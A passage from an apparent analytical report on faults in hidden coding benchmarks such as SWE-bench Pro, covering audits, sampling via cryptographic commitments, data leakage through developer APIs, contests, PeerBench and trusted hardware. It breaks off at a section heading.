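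|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | Correct solutions fail | The pylint tests require a function name that the description omits |
| Underspecified description | Reasonable solutions fail | The original change to a mathematics library fixed three bugs, and the tests cover all three, but the description mentions one |
| Low-coverage tests | Incomplete solutions pass | Tests of a new cache cover only its error handling, so a cache that stores nothing passes |
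| Misleading description | Models fail by following instructions | The description of a text format shows one space where the tests require two |

The misleading description belongs to a task from Open Library, an online book catalogue. The model has to write a function that turns an entry in a book's table of contents into a line of text. The description specifies the format down to the spacing, and its example for the first chapter has one space before a vertical bar, but the hidden tests require two. A model that copies the example exactly therefore fails, though it could pass if it remembered Open Library's own code instead.

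Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the true number of faults may be higher. But the engineers reviewed only flagged tasks, which may have made them more inclined to find faults. "Not broken" was not the most common label for any of the 286 flagged tasks, yet OpenAI counts only 249 as broken. It does not explain how it used the five engineers' labels to decide whether a task was broken.

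### OpenAI's interest and Scale AI's response

OpenAI's own models are scored on these benchmarks. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the second audit to 8 July, the week OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, had scored 31 points on SWE-bench Pro in Artificial Analysis's tests, compared with 64 to 84 on other benchmarks. When Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro in its index in June, Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook a Claude model. OpenAI therefore stood to gain if people stopped trusting SWE-bench Pro.

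Scale AI does not appear to have answered the audit directly. Its closest reply is the October paper on SWE-Bench Pro V2, in which Dan and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate and report their own review. Of the 731 public tasks, they repaired 391 and discarded 89, a total of 480, or 66 percent.

That figure is not comparable with OpenAI's 30 percent, because in 247 of the 480 tasks the main problem was in the grading software or the container. OpenAI's four kinds of fault correspond roughly to three of Scale AI's categories: unstated requirements (141 tasks), descriptions that contradict the tests (15) and tests that miss part of the change (34). Together they cover 190 tasks, or 26 percent, close to the 27.4 percent from OpenAI's agent review. The two lists may not contain the same tasks, and many of Scale AI's repairs were short clarifications. Still, Scale AI has no obvious motive to exaggerate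 the faults in its own benchmark, so its similar result makes it hard to dismiss OpenAI's figure as self-serving.

Some of the repairs changed results sharply. One task is to write a scanner that lists the applications installed on a Mac. The hidden test required the name "Sample", but the instructions led models to report "Sample.app" or an error message. No model had solved the task before Dan and colleagues added the missing rule. All five systems they tested afterwards solved it.

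### Requirements that only the tests contain

Many coding benchmarks have tasks with unstated requirements. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) cites an inspection of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, which found that 10 percent lacked necessary information, such as exact names. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) reports faults in 28 Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks, about a third of the benchmark. In 57 percent of those 28 tasks, the instructions did not match the automatic check. In one task, the model had to speed up a database query. The check also required the database file to remain byte-for-byte unchanged, but this was not in the instructions.

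*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) describes a larger review, in which three AI models from different companies compared task descriptions with the hidden tests. For 1,699 descriptions that needed more work, they reported 8,539 missing requirements, or about five per description. Because all three models read each description, the total may count the same omission more than once.

A program can find one common type of omission without human judgement. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) compares each gold patch with its tests and lists the new names that the patch defines and the tests use. Of 131 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, 66 had at least one such name. The share of tasks with this omission across the benchmark is probably lower, because the selection favoured tasks whose solutions introduce new names, and the task descriptions may already mention some of those names.

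The owner can add the missing details to the description, but this may give away part of the solution. For one SWE-bench Pro task, a minimal hint gives a new function's name, file and inputs. A fuller hint, 13 times as long, also gives the system command to run, the values to prefer and the error to raise. In tests on SWE-bench Pro, fuller hints raised scores more than minimal ones did, but by disclosing part of the solution. Giving minimal hints for more names made little difference to one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. It solved 91 of the 131 tasks when the hints covered an average of 1.2 names per task, and 92 to 95 when they covered an average of about 5 to 17.

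### Tests that accept wrong answers

OpenAI's February audit was unlikely to find weak tests because it started from tasks that o3 often failed. Researchers who start from passing solutions find many weak tests. Yu, Cao and colleagues (*SWE-ABS*, 2026) wrote stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified and ran them on 11,041 patches that the original tests had accepted. The new tests rejected 19.78 percent of these patches, and the leading agent's score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 percent, moving it from first place to fifth.

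In *TestJack*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent compare each passing solution with the task's written requirements and write tests for any requirement the solution seemed to miss. They kept a test only if the gold patch passed it and a second agent confirmed that the description called for the behaviour. Of 4,487 passing solutions across five benchmarks, 34.4 percent failed at least one such test. Some of these verdicts may be wrong, because an AI decided what each description required. Yao and colleagues point out that methods like that of Yu and colleagues have a different weakness, because their tests may copy incidental details of the gold patch and so reject correct solutions.

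Faults in the two directions do not simply cancel out. Suppose a model really solves a share *a* of the tasks, the tests reject a correct solution with probability *b*, and they accept a wrong one with probability *w*. Its expected score is

*a*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *a*)*w*.

If the tests reject 20 percent of correct solutions (*b*) and accept 10 percent of wrong ones (*w*), a model that really solves 80 percent of the tasks scores 66, and one that solves 50 percent scores 45. The gap between them shrinks from 30 points to 21. Faulty tests also increase the advantage a model gets from contamination. If a third model also solves 80 percent but has memorized the names and formats the tests require, they never reject its correct solutions. It scores 82, which is 16 points more than an equally able model that has not seen the code.

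### How public tasks exposed the faults

Outsiders found many of these faults because they could read the tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, appeared the day after OpenAI recommended the benchmark and more than four months before the company changed its mind. Its author had audited 100 random tasks, with analysis by Claude, and found that the tests often barely checked the requested feature. In one task, users should be able to register without an email address, but the tests always supply one. In another, the tests pass only if an "is not one of" rule wrongly returns false for a value that is not on the list.

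A commenter who audited the whole set judged 15 to 24 percent of the tasks unsolvable. They reported the problem to the benchmark's repository and got no reply.

None of this work covered SWE-bench Pro's 858 held-out tasks or its 276 commercial ones, and SWE-Bench Pro V2 revises only the public tasks. At the 30 percent fault rate OpenAI estimated for the public tasks, about 340 of the hidden ones would be faulty. Scale AI may have repaired them privately, but readers of its commercial leaderboard cannot check whether it has.

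### Auditing a sample that the owner cannot choose

An owner who wants to reassure readers could invite an auditor to inspect a few tasks. But an owner who picks those tasks can pick good ones, and one who lets the auditor pick can quietly repair each task before handing it over. Rajore, Chandran and colleagues (2024), in *TRUCE*, a system for testing models on private benchmarks, describe a procedure that prevents both:

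1. The owner publishes a commitment to every task.
2. The auditor chooses some of the tasks at random.
3. The owner opens only the chosen commitments, which reveals those tasks to the auditor.
4. The auditor confirms that each task matches its commitment, then checks its quality.

Rajore and colleagues compare a commitment to a locked box that the auditor holds and only the owner can unlock. One common way to build the box uses a hash function *H*, which turns data of any length into a short fingerprint. The owner joins each task to a long random number *r* and publishes

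*c* = *H*(*r*, task).

To open the commitment, the owner gives the auditor *r* and the task, and the auditor recalculates *c*. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly find a different task that gives the same fingerprint. The random number *r* is needed because many hidden tasks come from public code, and without it a developer could hash likely candidates and look for a match.

The commitment should cover the container, the grading script and the list of graded tests, as well as the description and the gold patch. Otherwise the auditor would miss the grading and container defects that made up about half of Scale AI's repairs. The auditor should count a task as faulty if the owner refuses to open it, because otherwise the owner could withhold faulty tasks. The auditor and the owner could show that they did not agree on the sample in advance by deriving it from a public lottery drawn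 after the owner publishes the commitments.

### How many tasks to check

If a share *s* of the tasks is sound, the chance that *k* random checks all pass is at most *s*ᵏ. In an example from Rajore and colleagues, fewer than 95 percent of the tasks are sound, so the chance that 100 checks all pass is below 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 percent. The table gives the same calculation for other cases.

| Share of tasks that are faulty | 10 checks all pass | 30 checks all pass | 100 checks all pass |
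|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 74% | 37% |
| 5% | 60% | 21% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 35% | 4% | Below 0.01% |
| 30% | 2.8% | Below 0.01% | Below 0.01% |

Checking ten tasks would probably have been enough to expose a benchmark with SWE-bench Pro's fault rate. Ten tasks are about 1 percent of its held-out split, few enough to be worth checking to find out whether the hidden tasks share the public ones' problems. Detecting a fault rate of 5 percent takes far more checks.

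These percentages are the chance that a bad benchmark passes. To work out how likely it is that a benchmark which passed is bad, one would also need to know how common bad benchmarks are.

If an audit requires every sampled task to pass, good benchmarks will often fail. A benchmark with faults in only 1 percent of its tasks would fail a 100-task audit 63 percent of the time. Publishing the number of faults with a margin of error is more informative. If an auditor found 10 faulty tasks in a random sample of 100, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share of faulty tasks in the whole set would run from about 5 to 18 percent.

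*Benchmark Factory* (2026) reports a small audit of this sort, though by engineers from the benchmark makers' own organisation. They rated 30 random tasks out of about 600 and found 6 poor. On a simple calculation, that result is compatible with 8 to 39 percent of the full set being poor. They also judged 5 of the 58 grades they examined to be wrong. In all five cases, the agent had failed for leaving out details that the task never specified.

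### When reviewers disagree

The calculation assumes that the auditor recognises every faulty task. If the auditor misses half of them, the chance that a set with 30 percent faulty tasks passes ten checks rises from 2.8 to about 20 percent. The chance that a set with 5 percent faulty tasks passes 100 checks rises from 0.6 to 8 percent. Conversely, if the auditor wrongly rejects 5 percent of sound tasks, a benchmark with no faulty tasks has only a 0.6 percent chance of passing 100 checks.

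Errors on this scale are plausible. In OpenAI's July audit, the kinds of fault identified by the engineers and the agents overlapped in 74 percent of cases. Scale AI's engineers examined 200 tasks that its AI audits had flagged and found no real fault behind the flags on 45 of them. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) reuses the labels from OpenAI's 2024 review of SWE-bench's tasks, keeping only tasks on which all three engineers agreed. After some further cleaning, 1,076 of the 1,699 tasks remain with labels for the clarity of the description, and 833, less than half, with labels for the quality of the tests.

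An auditor can settle many disagreements by running code. Dan and colleagues gave each rewritten description to an engineer who had not seen the original task or the gold patch, and released the new version only if that engineer's solution passed the hidden tests. An auditor could do the same with opened tasks. If a competent engineer follows the description and fails, the auditor can check whether the description states the requirement that the failing test checks. To show that tests are too weak, an auditor can point to a solution that passes them but clearly breaks a written requirement, as in the work of Yao and colleagues.

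The owner should also give the auditor transcripts and patches from models' attempts at each opened task, including some from attempts that passed, because some tests look reasonable until a good solution fails them. One of Scale AI's AI audits compared the documents for each task without running anything, and another studied failed attempts by strong models. The second flagged 54 tasks, 39 of which the first had missed.

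*Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* estimates that human review takes 1.05 working hours and costs about $100 per task, so an audit of 100 tasks would cost roughly $10,000. Having engineers solve each task from scratch would cost more.

### What happens to the opened tasks

Each opened task loses some of its protection. A sample of 100 would open 12 percent of SWE-bench Pro's held-out split and 36 percent of its commercial split. The owner can keep using the opened tasks if the auditor keeps them confidential, but readers must then trust the auditor's judgement as well as its discretion. If the owner publishes them instead, anyone can check the verdict, but the owner has to retire those tasks. Publishing seems better for a benchmark that many people rely on. The owner can prepare for this by writing about 100 spare tasks and committing to the whole collection before the sample is drawn. Because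 the sample is random, it is good evidence about the tasks that stay hidden.

Purchased company code is harder, since the contract may forbid publication. A confidential audit may then be the only choice.

Rajore and colleagues suggest a check that reveals no tasks: running an audit program over the entire hidden set and releasing only its result. For a coding benchmark, the program could count the tasks whose gold patch fails the tests, the tasks that pass with no patch, and the tasks whose tests use a new name that the description omits. These counts would miss the Open Library spacing error, which a person or an AI model has to notice. Someone also has to vouch that the owner ran the program honestly and on the right tasks.

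If the sample turns up faults, repairing only the opened tasks leaves the unopened ones just as likely to be faulty as before. The owner has to search the whole set for the same kinds of fault, publish new commitments and submit to a new random draw.

### Keeping the audited set in use

A dishonest owner could pass an audit with one set of tasks and test models on another. To prevent this, Rajore and colleagues propose giving the auditor and the developers the same public commitments and requiring proof during each test that the tasks match them. The proof can come from a trusted execution environment that checks the tasks against the commitments, or from a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it.

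An easier but weaker check is to draw a few more tasks at random after the test. The owner would open these tasks and the files it used to grade them, and the auditor would compare those files with the original commitments. If the owner had swapped 10 percent of the tasks, 20 checks would catch at least one swap about 88 percent of the time. But the owner would have to commit to the grading files before the draw, and each check would use up another task.

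Tasks can become faulty even when their owner is honest and every committed file stays the same. *Benchmarks as Software* found that 43 percent of the faulty tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 depended on something outside the benchmark, such as a website or a software package, that had changed since release. The owner can catch many of these by rerunning every gold patch before each round of tests and setting aside any task whose patch no longer passes.

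## Deciding who holds the tests and who runs the models

An audit can show that hidden tasks are sound, but not that a published score came from running the model on them. Without secure hardware or cryptography to prove this, readers have to trust whoever holds the tests and whoever runs the model. Benchmark owners and model developers can divide these jobs in four main ways.

### Four ways to run a hidden test

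| Arrangement | Who sees the tasks | Who holds the model | Who could cheat | What an outsider can verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer runs the test | Owner and developer | Developer | Developer | Almost nothing |
| The owner calls the developer's API | Owner, and the developer in part | Developer | Either one | The harness and settings, if the owner publishes them |
| The owner hosts an open-weight model | Owner | Anyone | Owner | The same, plus how the model does on public tasks |
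| A third party receives both | Owner and third party | Developer and third party | Third party, alone or with either side | The third party's procedures and past record |

Developers usually test their own models before a release. For each release, OpenAI reports results on outside benchmarks and on its own, where it is owner, developer and evaluator at once. Even on public benchmarks, developers' results can be hard to check. Vals AI, in *New Finance Agent Benchmark Released*, notes that developers use different methods to report SWE-bench scores, and that repeating the runs takes a lot of computing power. A developer that runs a hidden test has even more freedom, because it can train on the tasks or report the best of several attempts, and no outsider can repeat the run.

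An API lets customers send requests to a model on the developer's servers. If the benchmark's owner runs the test through an API, the owner keeps the hidden tests and gold patches, and the developer keeps the model. The developer can't choose which runs to report, but it can log the tasks. If it recognises the owner's account, it could also serve that account a better model than ordinary customers get. The owner can make this harder by using an ordinary customer account, though the developer may still recognise the test from a familiar harness.

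With an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, the benchmark's owner can run the tests on its own machines, so the developer learns only the score. Outsiders can download the same model and try the owner's harness on public tasks, which would reveal a faulty setup but not a false score on the hidden tasks. This arrangement is the safest for the tasks, but it excludes closed models.

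A third party that receives both the tasks and the model can keep the tasks hidden from the model's developer and the model hidden from the benchmark's owner. Rajore and colleagues point out that both sides then depend on the third party completely. Most outside testing of closed models offers less protection because the tester calls the developer's API. This prevents the developer from misreporting its own score, but it still sends the tasks to the developer's servers.

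### What reaches the developer's servers

A question-and-answer test sends one question per API call, whereas the harness for a coding test sends the issue text and then the output of every command, including the contents of each file the model opens.

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) tested seven models on 100 tasks that engineers wrote for real open-source projects. Pigott published 24 of the tasks and held out the other 76. The median run took between 33 and 166 steps, depending on the model. Five of the models are closed and come from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Each of the five attempted every task five times, so their developers' servers have probably handled about 1,900 runs on held-out tasks.

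A successful run also leaves a working solution in the log, because the model writes its patch there. The developer doesn't know which patches passed, since it doesn't have the hidden tests. It could make a good guess by comparing several attempts at the same task, and it would know if the owner published results for each task.

Researchers have worried about this kind of exposure since the first wave of research on ChatGPT. Rajore and colleagues cite *Leak, Cheat, Repeat*, a 2024 study by Balloccu and colleagues that reviewed papers testing OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It found that 42 percent of these papers may have leaked benchmark data, because the researchers had used the models in ways that did not rule out later training on their inputs. The study put the total at 4.7 million samples from 263 benchmarks.

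That figure estimates how much data OpenAI could have used, and does not show that the company trained on any of it. It is also little evidence of what today's terms allow. But a much smaller leak would make a coding benchmark worthless. The two hidden splits of SWE-bench Pro contain 1,134 tasks in total, and one complete test run through an API exposes them all.

Benchmark data can leak into training without any dishonesty. Rajore and colleagues note that even a developer that wants to exclude the data may find it hard to pick out among users' requests. The benchmark's owner could help by adding a canary string to each request, but the string would also reveal to the developer, and perhaps to the model, that the request was part of a test.

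### No-retention terms and first exposures

Under a no-retention agreement, the developer promises to delete requests and replies once the model has answered. This takes the owner little effort and makes training on the tasks a breach of contract. But neither the owner nor the reader can see whether the developer deleted anything. Owners should also check for exceptions, such as copies kept to investigate misuse, because a task about fixing a security flaw can look like an attack.

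An owner could test whether developers keep the promise by giving each one a copy of a task with a different invented detail, such as an odd function name. If a developer's later model produced the name that only that developer had received, the owner would have strong evidence that the developer had kept the data. The owner would learn little if no model produced such a name, because a model can be trained on text without being able to recite it.

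Another remedy is to count only the score from a developer's first exposure to the tasks, as Scale Labs says it does. This also guards against a company logging the tasks during one test and training its next model on them. Truong and colleagues report that Scale AI's SEAL leaderboards block models that may have seen the prompts through an API.

A strict version of the rule uses up tasks quickly. If Scale AI divided its 858 held-out tasks into six batches of 143, each developer could have six clean tests. Those might last little more than a year, since developers release models every few months or more often. Each score would also be less precise. At a pass rate of 50 percent, the 95 percent margin of error would be about 8.2 points, compared with 3.3 for the full set.

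### Contests that run offline

A contest can avoid API calls by requiring entrants to submit their models. Konwinski (2024), in *konwinski prize*, announced such a contest, the K Prize, and offered $1 million for the first open-source AI to score above 90 percent. He wanted a version of SWE-bench on which nobody could cheat.

Entrants in the first round of the K Prize had to submit their systems by 12 March 2025. The organisers then built the test from GitHub issues filed after that date. Konwinski (2025), in *K Prize round one closed; what's next*, reports that 616 teams entered and that he accepted no new submissions while his team collected the tasks. The systems ran offline, so they could not look up answers or send tasks to anyone. Keeping the tasks secret mattered much less than usual, because they did not exist when the entrants finished their work.

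The winner, Eduardo Rocha de Andrade, scored 7.5 percent and received $50,000, according to Digital Watch's *New benchmark exposes limits of current AI tools*. This July 2025 result appears to be the latest the contest has published, so it doesn't measure current models. It is also poor evidence of how much contamination had raised SWE-bench scores. In *A new AI coding challenge just published its first results*, Konwinski says the contest's limits on computing power favour smaller and open models, whereas large closed models held many of the top scores on SWE-bench.

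Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* that contests are the best answer to leakage and contamination. Most of them worked at Kaggle, which hosts the K Prize and many similar contests, so they had an interest in that conclusion. Their case is strong for systems that people are willing to hand over, but much weaker for the models most readers want to compare, because developers treat those models as trade secrets.

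Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025) warn in *Benchmarking is Broken* that people who write tests after a model appears can choose items that favour or handicap it. Tests written earlier avoid this problem but have more time to leak. Contest organisers who build the test after the deadline can limit their freedom to choose items by publishing a rule in advance, for example to use every new issue from a fixed list of projects that passes certain automatic checks.

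Running other people's systems is also difficult. *The KiTS21 Challenge* (2023) describes a contest to find kidney tumours in medical scans. The organisers planned to have teams submit their systems in sealed containers for private testing, but dropped the plan after more than half of the teams that submitted containers ran out of time or memory on the borrowed cloud system. In an earlier round, the organisers had sent teams the scans without the answers and collected their predictions. If a coding contest did the same, entrants would have time to solve the tasks by hand.

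Some contests use two hidden test sets. In ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, which tests abstract reasoning, a semi-private set determines the live standings and a private set determines the winners. Entrants can tune their systems to the standings without learning anything about the private set. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* describes a related contest in which the organisers reward open-source solutions midway through, so outsiders can inspect how the leading systems work.

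Other contests accept only the part of a system that entrants want to improve. *Challenge on Optimization of Context Collection for Code Completion* (2025) describes a contest in which entrants chose which pieces of a project to show a code-completion model. The organisers, from the software company JetBrains, called the models themselves and paid for most of the calls. This arrangement would let entrants build on closed models without access to their weights, though API calls would again expose the tasks.

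### What the SAT and NIST do differently

The College Board writes, holds and runs the SAT, so it could misreport the results. Truong and colleagues attribute people's trust in it partly to outside reviewers and partly to studies that compare students' scores with their later college grades. Readers can evaluate these studies without seeing the test questions.

A benchmark owner could do something similar by comparing hidden scores with the share of each model's patches that maintainers accept in ordinary work. This would be one of the best checks on a test that outsiders can't read. But it would take time, and developers may replace a model before the results are in. The College Board's questions are also easier to keep secret, because a student remembers a few at most, while an API call delivers the whole task in a form that a computer can store.

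The Face Recognition Vendor Test, run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is closer to the third-party arrangement. Any vendor can submit algorithms, and NIST tests them all in the same environment on images that it often keeps secret even after the test. NIST also publishes the kinds of error the algorithms make, including how the errors differ between demographic groups. It has no face-recognition product to sell, which Truong and colleagues consider a main reason for its credibility.

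NIST's method would be hard to apply to large language models. A face-recognition algorithm can run on modest hardware, but a leading language model needs many specialised chips. Developers would also probably demand strong security before handing over a model's weights, since a thief who copied them would have the whole product. Until developers hand over the weights, a public body can test closed models only through the developers' servers, as an ordinary evaluator does.

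Truong and colleagues describe SEAL as similar to NIST's test in many ways, since Scale AI keeps the tasks private and explains its methods. But Scale AI also sells training data to developers. The training tasks it sells may resemble the ones in its tests, perhaps because the same specialists write both. A client's model would then have an advantage even if nobody at either company leaked a task. Meta also bought 49 percent of Scale AI in 2025, and Scale AI's leaderboards rank Meta's models against its rivals' models.

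### Owners with a stake in the result

FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems made by Epoch AI, is the best-known case of a developer paying for a test of its own models. OpenAI funded it, but Epoch AI did not disclose this until December 2024, when OpenAI announced a record score for its model o3. Epoch AI then acknowledged that OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, under a verbal agreement not to train on them. Epoch AI also planned to keep a hold-out set of about 50 problems for independent checks.

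OpenAI's access to the problems weakened the test more than its funding did. A developer can fund a benchmark without seeing the problems, and the results would still be useful to everyone. Once OpenAI had the problems, other people had to rely on its promise, and they could not take that into account until they knew about the arrangement. The hold-out set helps, but it has only 50 problems, so a score of 25 percent has a 95 percent margin of error of about 12 points. Only a large difference between scores on the problems OpenAI had seen and those it had not would stand out.

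Companies that build or buy coding tools also run their own tests. The financial software company Ramp introduced Ramp SWE-Bench in June 2026. Ramp is a customer of two of the largest developers, as described in OpenAI's *How Ramp engineers accelerate code review with Codex* (2026) and a similar account by Anthropic. A customer has good reason to find out which model works best on its own code, which is close to what readers want to know. But Ramp now also offers its own coding agent, Inspect, in early access, which gives it a reason to prefer tests on which Inspect does well. Inspect's users can choose between models, so Ramp has less reason to favour any one developer.

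*FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) comes from Cognition, which sells the Devin coding agent, and its results include Cognition's own model, SWE-2. SWE-2 scored 50.0 percent on the previous version of the benchmark, third among the six models listed, but 23.9 percent on the new version, where it came last. Claude Opus 5.5 fell only from 54.6 to 45.5 percent. SWE-2 may have fallen further because the new tasks are larger and the marking is stricter, or because Cognition had tuned it, deliberately or not, to the kind of task in the older benchmark. Cognition published the result even though it makes its own model look bad, which counts in the company's favour.

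A private test can also be too small to support a ranking. Specific Labs' *Real-SWE Benchmark* (2026) uses code licensed from companies, which protects it well against contamination, but it has only ten tasks. Eight combinations of model and harness attempted each task eight times, and the best, Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, solved 38.8 percent. If its 80 attempts were independent, the standard error would be 5.4 points. But attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, where a model solves a given task either every time or never, the standard error would be 15 points.

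An owner can favour a model without falsifying anything. Wohnig and colleagues give the example of two models that each solve half of all possible tasks. If the owner keeps only the tasks that the first solves and the second fails, the first scores 100 percent and the second zero. Real selection is less extreme but skews scores in the same way. Pigott chose the final tasks for ExpertCrowd-SWE because they were difficult for current models. If only some of the ranked models were used in that selection, those models would be at a disadvantage. Owners should therefore name the models they used to choose tasks, as well as their funders, customers and anyone who has seen the tests.

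### Auditing the run

In an audited evaluation, someone other than the evaluator checks the run itself. Two public leaderboards already do this. SWE-bench marks entries whose runs its team performed or directly checked, and Princeton University's HAL marks results its team has reproduced. In *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, Willison (2026) welcomed a full run of current models by SWE-bench's team because so many published scores come from the models' own developers.

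These checks are easier with public tasks, because an auditor who sees a hidden set is one more party who could leak it. The owner can limit the risk by having the auditor work on the owner's machines and see only a sample of the tasks. The evaluator should first finalize its list of results, so that it cannot change the sampled ones afterwards. The auditor then draws tasks at random, runs the same model on them through a separate account and compares the outcomes.

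Suppose an evaluator reports 80 percent for a model whose true pass rate is lower. An auditor who reruns 100 tasks and tests at the usual 5 percent significance level would almost always notice the discrepancy if the true rate were 60 percent, but only about two times in three if it were 70 percent. Comparing results task by task makes detection more likely because it removes the variation due to which tasks are in the sample. Even then, an audit of this size is more likely to catch an invented score than the best of three honest runs.

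### Hidden coding tests in use

A shared hidden split is a set of secret tasks used to score many developers' models under the same rules. Several coding benchmarks in 2026 at least partly fit this description.

| Test | Hidden tasks | Who holds the tests | Who runs the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 480, though anyone can read the issues | SWE-bench | Entrants |
| SWE-bench Pro, commercial split | 276 | Scale AI | Scale AI |
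| ExpertCrowd-SWE | 76 | Pigott | Pigott |
| ProgramBench Vetted | 50 | Vetto | Vetto |
| Real-SWE | 10 | Specific Labs | Specific Labs |

In Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, agents must rebuild a program they can run but not read. Vetto also recommends this kind of task for training models. A company that supplied both the tests and the training tasks would have the same conflict of interest as Scale AI.

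SWE-bench Multimodal comes closest to a shared service. Jimenez and colleagues introduced scoring on its private test split in January 2025. Entrants submit only patches, so developers keep their models' weights and the service doesn't need to call an API. This protects the hidden tests better than the score, because nothing shows that the model wrote the patches, and its developer could have found the original fixes on GitHub.

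In every row of the table, one organisation controls the hidden tests. None of these benchmarks appears to divide that control among independent institutions, so readers still have to trust that organisation.

### How PeerBench works

PeerBench is a proposal to spread this trust among many people. Wohnig and colleagues compare it to a supervised exam with a question bank that is always changing. Their design has these steps:

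1. Test writers, reviewers and developers register with credentials such as a university email address. Writers and reviewers also put down collateral, a deposit that they can lose for misconduct.
2. A writer submits a test with a program that scores the answers, and the platform records a commitment to both.
3. The platform has the test put to every registered model. The writer stores the answers and calculates the scores.
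4. At least three randomly chosen reviewers rate the test from −1 to 2. They see small random portions of it in a form that is hard to copy, such as images, and check that the scores match the logs.
5. The test joins a bank of fixed size. To make room, the platform retires any test with no weight, or otherwise the oldest one.
6. The platform publishes the retired test with the models' answers, the scores and the reviews. It never uses that test again.

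Delayed publication is the most useful part of the design because outsiders eventually see everything, including tasks with unfair tests, and can compare it with the original commitments. But customers and investors may act on a score long before outsiders can check it.

A prototype is online, but it lacks some of the proposed protections. Wohnig and colleagues want every model to run in the same sealed sandbox. In the prototype, developers keep their models on their own servers and the test writers query them there, so each test reaches every registered developer. The prototype also prioritizes scoring new models immediately, on tests that their developers may already have received. Wohnig and colleagues present deposits and penalties as part of an "ideal workflow" and call for further research on whether the incentives would withstand attempts to cheat.

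For coding tasks, reviewers would need to work inside a sealed environment, as auditors of a hidden set do. A reviewer can judge a short question from an image, but has to run the code to find out whether a repository task works. Images also don't prevent copying, since a reviewer can photograph the screen and current models can read the text.

### Fees, keys and collusion

Wohnig and colleagues suggest funding such a system with modest submission fees and public money, and having a neutral body host it, such as NIST or the industry benchmarking consortium MLCommons. They also want to reward honest participants with deposits forfeited by dishonest ones. That income would disappear if the penalties deterred cheating, so fees or grants would have to cover most of the cost.

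Fees create their own conflict of interest if developers can choose which evaluator to pay. Wohnig and colleagues cite credit-rating agencies such as Moody's as an example of the oversight that financial markets depend on. But bond issuers usually pay for their own ratings, and many critics blamed this for the generous ratings given before the 2008 financial crisis. It would be safer for every developer to pay into a common fund and for someone else to assign the evaluator.

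Fresh coding tasks would be expensive. If a benchmark used 100 new tasks every three months and then published them, it would need 400 a year. Preparing them at the pace of Multi-SWE-bench's annotators would take about 17 people, and more if they wrote the tasks from scratch.

PeerBench has many test writers, but one central server authenticates uploads, schedules reviews, updates reputations and stores the files. Its operator could leak tests or send a favored writer's work to sympathetic reviewers. One way to reduce the risk of leaks is to encrypt the stored tasks and split the key among, say, five institutions, so that any three can unlock them together. No single institution could then leak the tasks from storage, though they would still be readable wherever the test was running.

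Random assignment of reviewers makes collusion harder but doesn't prevent it. If 20 percent of reviewers belonged to a dishonest group, at least two of the three reviewers of a given test would be members about 10 percent of the time. A group that submitted many tests would eventually get some approved.

PeerBench's incentives may also encourage reviewers to agree with one another too readily. A reviewer's reputation depends on how closely their ratings match the consensus, and reviewers can see earlier ratings, so they can easily look reliable by copying them. Hiding the ratings until all are in would fix this.

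The formula for a test's weight gives established writers an advantage. It is

weight = max(0, 0.7 × quality + 0.3 × min(2, reputation / 100)),

where quality is the reviewers' average rating and reputation grows with each good test. A test rated 0 from a writer with a reputation of 200 gets a weight of 0.6. A test rated 1 from a newcomer with no reputation gets 0.7, hardly more. A writer could build up a reputation honestly and then use it to pass off tests that favour one developer. Wohnig and colleagues describe the formula as one possible version and say that it may change.

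### Comparing scores as the tasks change

Scores are hard to compare over time when the tasks rotate, as they do on the live benchmarks. PeerBench calculates a model's score as a weighted average over its tests, without adjusting for their difficulty. Wohnig and colleagues include among their aims methods for aligning scores, but don't explain how they would work. They also mention discounting results as they age, which would lower a model's score even though neither the model nor its answers had changed.

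The fairest option is to test all registered models at the same time on the same secret tasks, then retire the tasks. Models in the same round are directly comparable, but developers have to wait for the next round, and models from different rounds have no tasks in common.

An owner can keep some tasks from one round to the next so that scores can be compared across rounds. If a quarter of the tasks retire at random each round, about 32 percent of the original set remains after four rounds. But developers that have taken part in every round have had the most opportunities to log the remaining tasks. If a new model does much better than its rivals on the old tasks, the owner cannot easily tell whether it has improved or has been trained on them.

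Another way is to run a few open-weight models in every round as a fixed reference. Their weights don't change, and the owner can host them, so testing them doesn't reveal the tasks to anyone else. Suppose a reference model scores 50 percent in one round and 40 percent in the next. The new tasks are probably harder, and a new model's 60 percent would equal roughly 70 percent on the old ones. The correction is imprecise because each score has some error. With 100 tasks per round and pass rates near 50 percent, comparing two models from different rounds through one reference would have a standard error of about 10 points if the errors were independent. It would be about 7 points if the errors of models that took the same tasks had a correlation of 0.5. Using several reference models would reduce the error a little, but only adding tasks would reduce it much.

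## Proving a score with secure hardware or cryptography

Readers have to trust whoever runs a hidden test, no matter how the benchmark's owner and the model's developer divide the work. They would need less trust if the machine could prove which program it had run while hiding the tasks and the model from its operator.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) runs a program in encrypted memory that the machine's operator cannot read or change, even with full control of the operating system. The chip also holds a secret signing key from its manufacturer. When a program starts, the hardware hashes the loaded software and signs the hash, along with any data the program supplies, to produce an attestation. Anyone can check the signature with the manufacturer's public key and check the hash by building the same software from its published source code.

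### An attested audit, step by step

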